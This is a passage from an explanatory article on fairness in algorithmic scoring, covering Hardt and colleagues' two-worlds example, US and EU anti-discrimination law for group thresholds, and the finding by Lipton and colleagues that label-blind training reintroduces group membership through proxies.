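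The usual response is to choose a better outcome to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour arrests for violent crime over drug arrests, because the racial mix of people arrested for violence matches what victims report. This is evidence that the objection about biased arrests doesn't apply to the Broward estimates, though it doesn't rule out bias in that county. In lending, default is closer to the event the lender cares about.

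### Two worlds with the same data

Whether to use one threshold or several can depend on facts that aren't in any table of scores, groups and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove this with the two imaginary worlds mentioned at the start.

Let A be +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, and let Y also be +1 or −1. In the first world, the chance of repaying is about 88% in group +1 and 12% in group −1. A feature F, say a person's financial activity, equals Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Within each outcome, F has no connection with the group. The best prediction combines the two:

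R = F + A, with chance of repaying 1/(1 + e^(−2R))

In the second world, wealth W directly determines the chance of repaying, through the same formula with W in place of R. The groups differ in wealth, and W is defined to have the same distribution in each group as R has in the first world. The joint distribution of score, group and outcome is therefore the same in both worlds.

Someone in group +1 with a score of 1 has an 88% chance of repaying, and someone in group −1 with a score of −1 has a 12% chance. In the first world, these two people have the same financial record (F = 0) and differ only in their group, while in the second world one is much richer than the other.

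| Rule, in either world | TPR, group +1 / −1 | FPR, group +1 / −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at a 50% chance of repaying | 98% / 50% | 50% / 2% |
| Group cut-offs that satisfy equalized odds | 84% / 84% | 16% / 16% |

In the first world, people in group −1 need a much better financial record than others to pass the single cut-off, whereas with group cut-offs the decision depends only on F. In the second, the decision depends only on wealth if there is a single cut-off, and group cut-offs lead to some people being accepted while wealthier people are rejected. Many people would prefer group cut-offs in the first world and the single cut-off in the second. The score is calibrated in both worlds, so a calibration test can't distinguish them either.

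Hardt and colleagues therefore describe their criterion as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness".

### The law in the United States

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, including decisions based openly on a protected characteristic and the deliberate use of a stand-in for one, such as the literacy tests that once kept black Americans from voting. *Disparate impact* is the unjustified harm that a neutral rule does to a protected group, whatever the motive. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most black employees and had little to do with the work.

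Group thresholds use the protected characteristic openly, so they risk being disparate treatment even when they are meant to help. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending but exempts certain special-purpose credit programmes that serve disadvantaged groups. Public bodies must also satisfy the Constitution's equal protection clause. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel could still cite race-conscious college admissions as lawful, but the Supreme Court ended the practice in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023).

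Courts have sometimes been more willing to accept the use of a group label to estimate risk than to set a threshold. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved a risk tool that used gender because this made the tool more accurate. The court considered due process and didn't rule on equal protection.

Disparate impact law gives a firm a reason to look for less discriminatory practices. Under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, a plaintiff must first show that a practice affects a group disproportionately. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiff can win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative* that would serve the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

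These cases usually compare selection rates, so a rule can satisfy equal opportunity and still look suspect. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's. When the mortgage bank equalized its true positive rates at 70%, it accepted 14.5% of young workers and 30% of experienced ones, so the young workers' rate was 48% of the experienced workers' rate. The guidelines don't govern lending, but a hiring rule with the same selection rates would fall below their 80% threshold.

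Wilms and Heitz suggest that their Pareto frontier could help a court decide whether an alternative exists, because a better rule is possible whenever the lender's rule falls short of the frontier. However, the rules on the frontier may need group thresholds that the lender can't lawfully use. The frontier therefore limits what any alternative could achieve, but a lender's falling short of it doesn't prove that a lawful alternative exists.

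In 2025 the federal government moved to limit disparate-impact liability. In April President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed restricting special-purpose credit programmes and removing disparate-impact liability from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

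An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the disparate-impact test, and private plaintiffs can bring cases that agencies decline. Some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws. The federal changes don't make group thresholds easier to defend, because they weaken the duty to avoid unequal results but leave the ban on unequal treatment in place.

### The law in the European Union

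European law makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The law allows direct discrimination by race or sex only under narrow exceptions, which generally don't include accuracy. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

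EU directives also permit "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages. The Court has read this narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. A lower threshold for one group goes further, since it can lead to choosing a person with a lower probability of success over someone with a higher one.

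A European bank may lack the data to check whether its lending is biased. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. The prohibition doesn't cover sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. High-risk systems include most credit scoring of individuals. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass them to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems and postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

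This permission fits an audit, or the design of a fairer model, better than it fits the 2016 method. The bank must know every new applicant's group for as long as it uses group thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data. Permission to process the data also doesn't allow the bank to treat people differently because of their group.

### Can a model reach parity without the label?

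Many researchers have tried to avoid the legal problem by using the group label only in training. The finished model does not take the label as an input, so two people with identical features get the same decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods *disparate learning processes* and argue that they mostly reintroduce group membership indirectly.

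If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can infer it and apply any group thresholds. If they reveal it partly, the model can only estimate the group, and it favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. They added hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but greater among women. A standard method of this kind made the hiring rates almost equal by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with over 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men with less.

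They found the same pattern in real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers introduced bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions in the data to rejections. The method then reversed 43 admissions, including those of five women whose other features were more typical of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the method favoured applicants in fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. Although the method is meant to help women, it would therefore disadvantage those entering machine learning.

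Group thresholds avoid this problem because they keep the order of applicants within each group. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for given acceptance rates, group thresholds are at least as accurate as the blind method. In the admissions data, women's predicted admission rate was 71.4% of men's without any correction. The blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Group thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy.

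These results concern acceptance rates, and Lipton and colleagues note that they don't directly apply to equality of opportunity. But the same difficulty arises if a bank has to infer the group. Two members of one group with the same p can then face different thresholds because one looks less typical. A rule that is blind to the group isn't always worse. In the example where post-processing did no better than a coin toss, a blind rule based on one feature equalized both error rates.

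Wilms and Heitz examined one model trained without the label on the census income data. They sorted people into 25 bands by estimated probability and counted how many the model accepted in each. When the model was optimized only for accuracy, both groups had roughly the same cut-off, near 50%. When the gap in acceptance rates was also limited to five points, the cut-off fell for one group and rose for the other, though less sharply than under explicit thresholds. Wilms and Heitz call this single case anecdotal but expect other methods that search for the best trade-offs to behave the same way.

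They then ask whether such a model also discriminates directly, if explicit group thresholds do. Lipton and colleagues had already argued that a model that fully reconstructs the label should be "no less legally suspect" than one that uses it openly. A rule against using the label is easy to check, but it may lead firms to adopt models that do the same thing less accurately and less visibly. With explicit thresholds, a regulator can at least see how much the standard differs between groups and decide whether the difference is justified.
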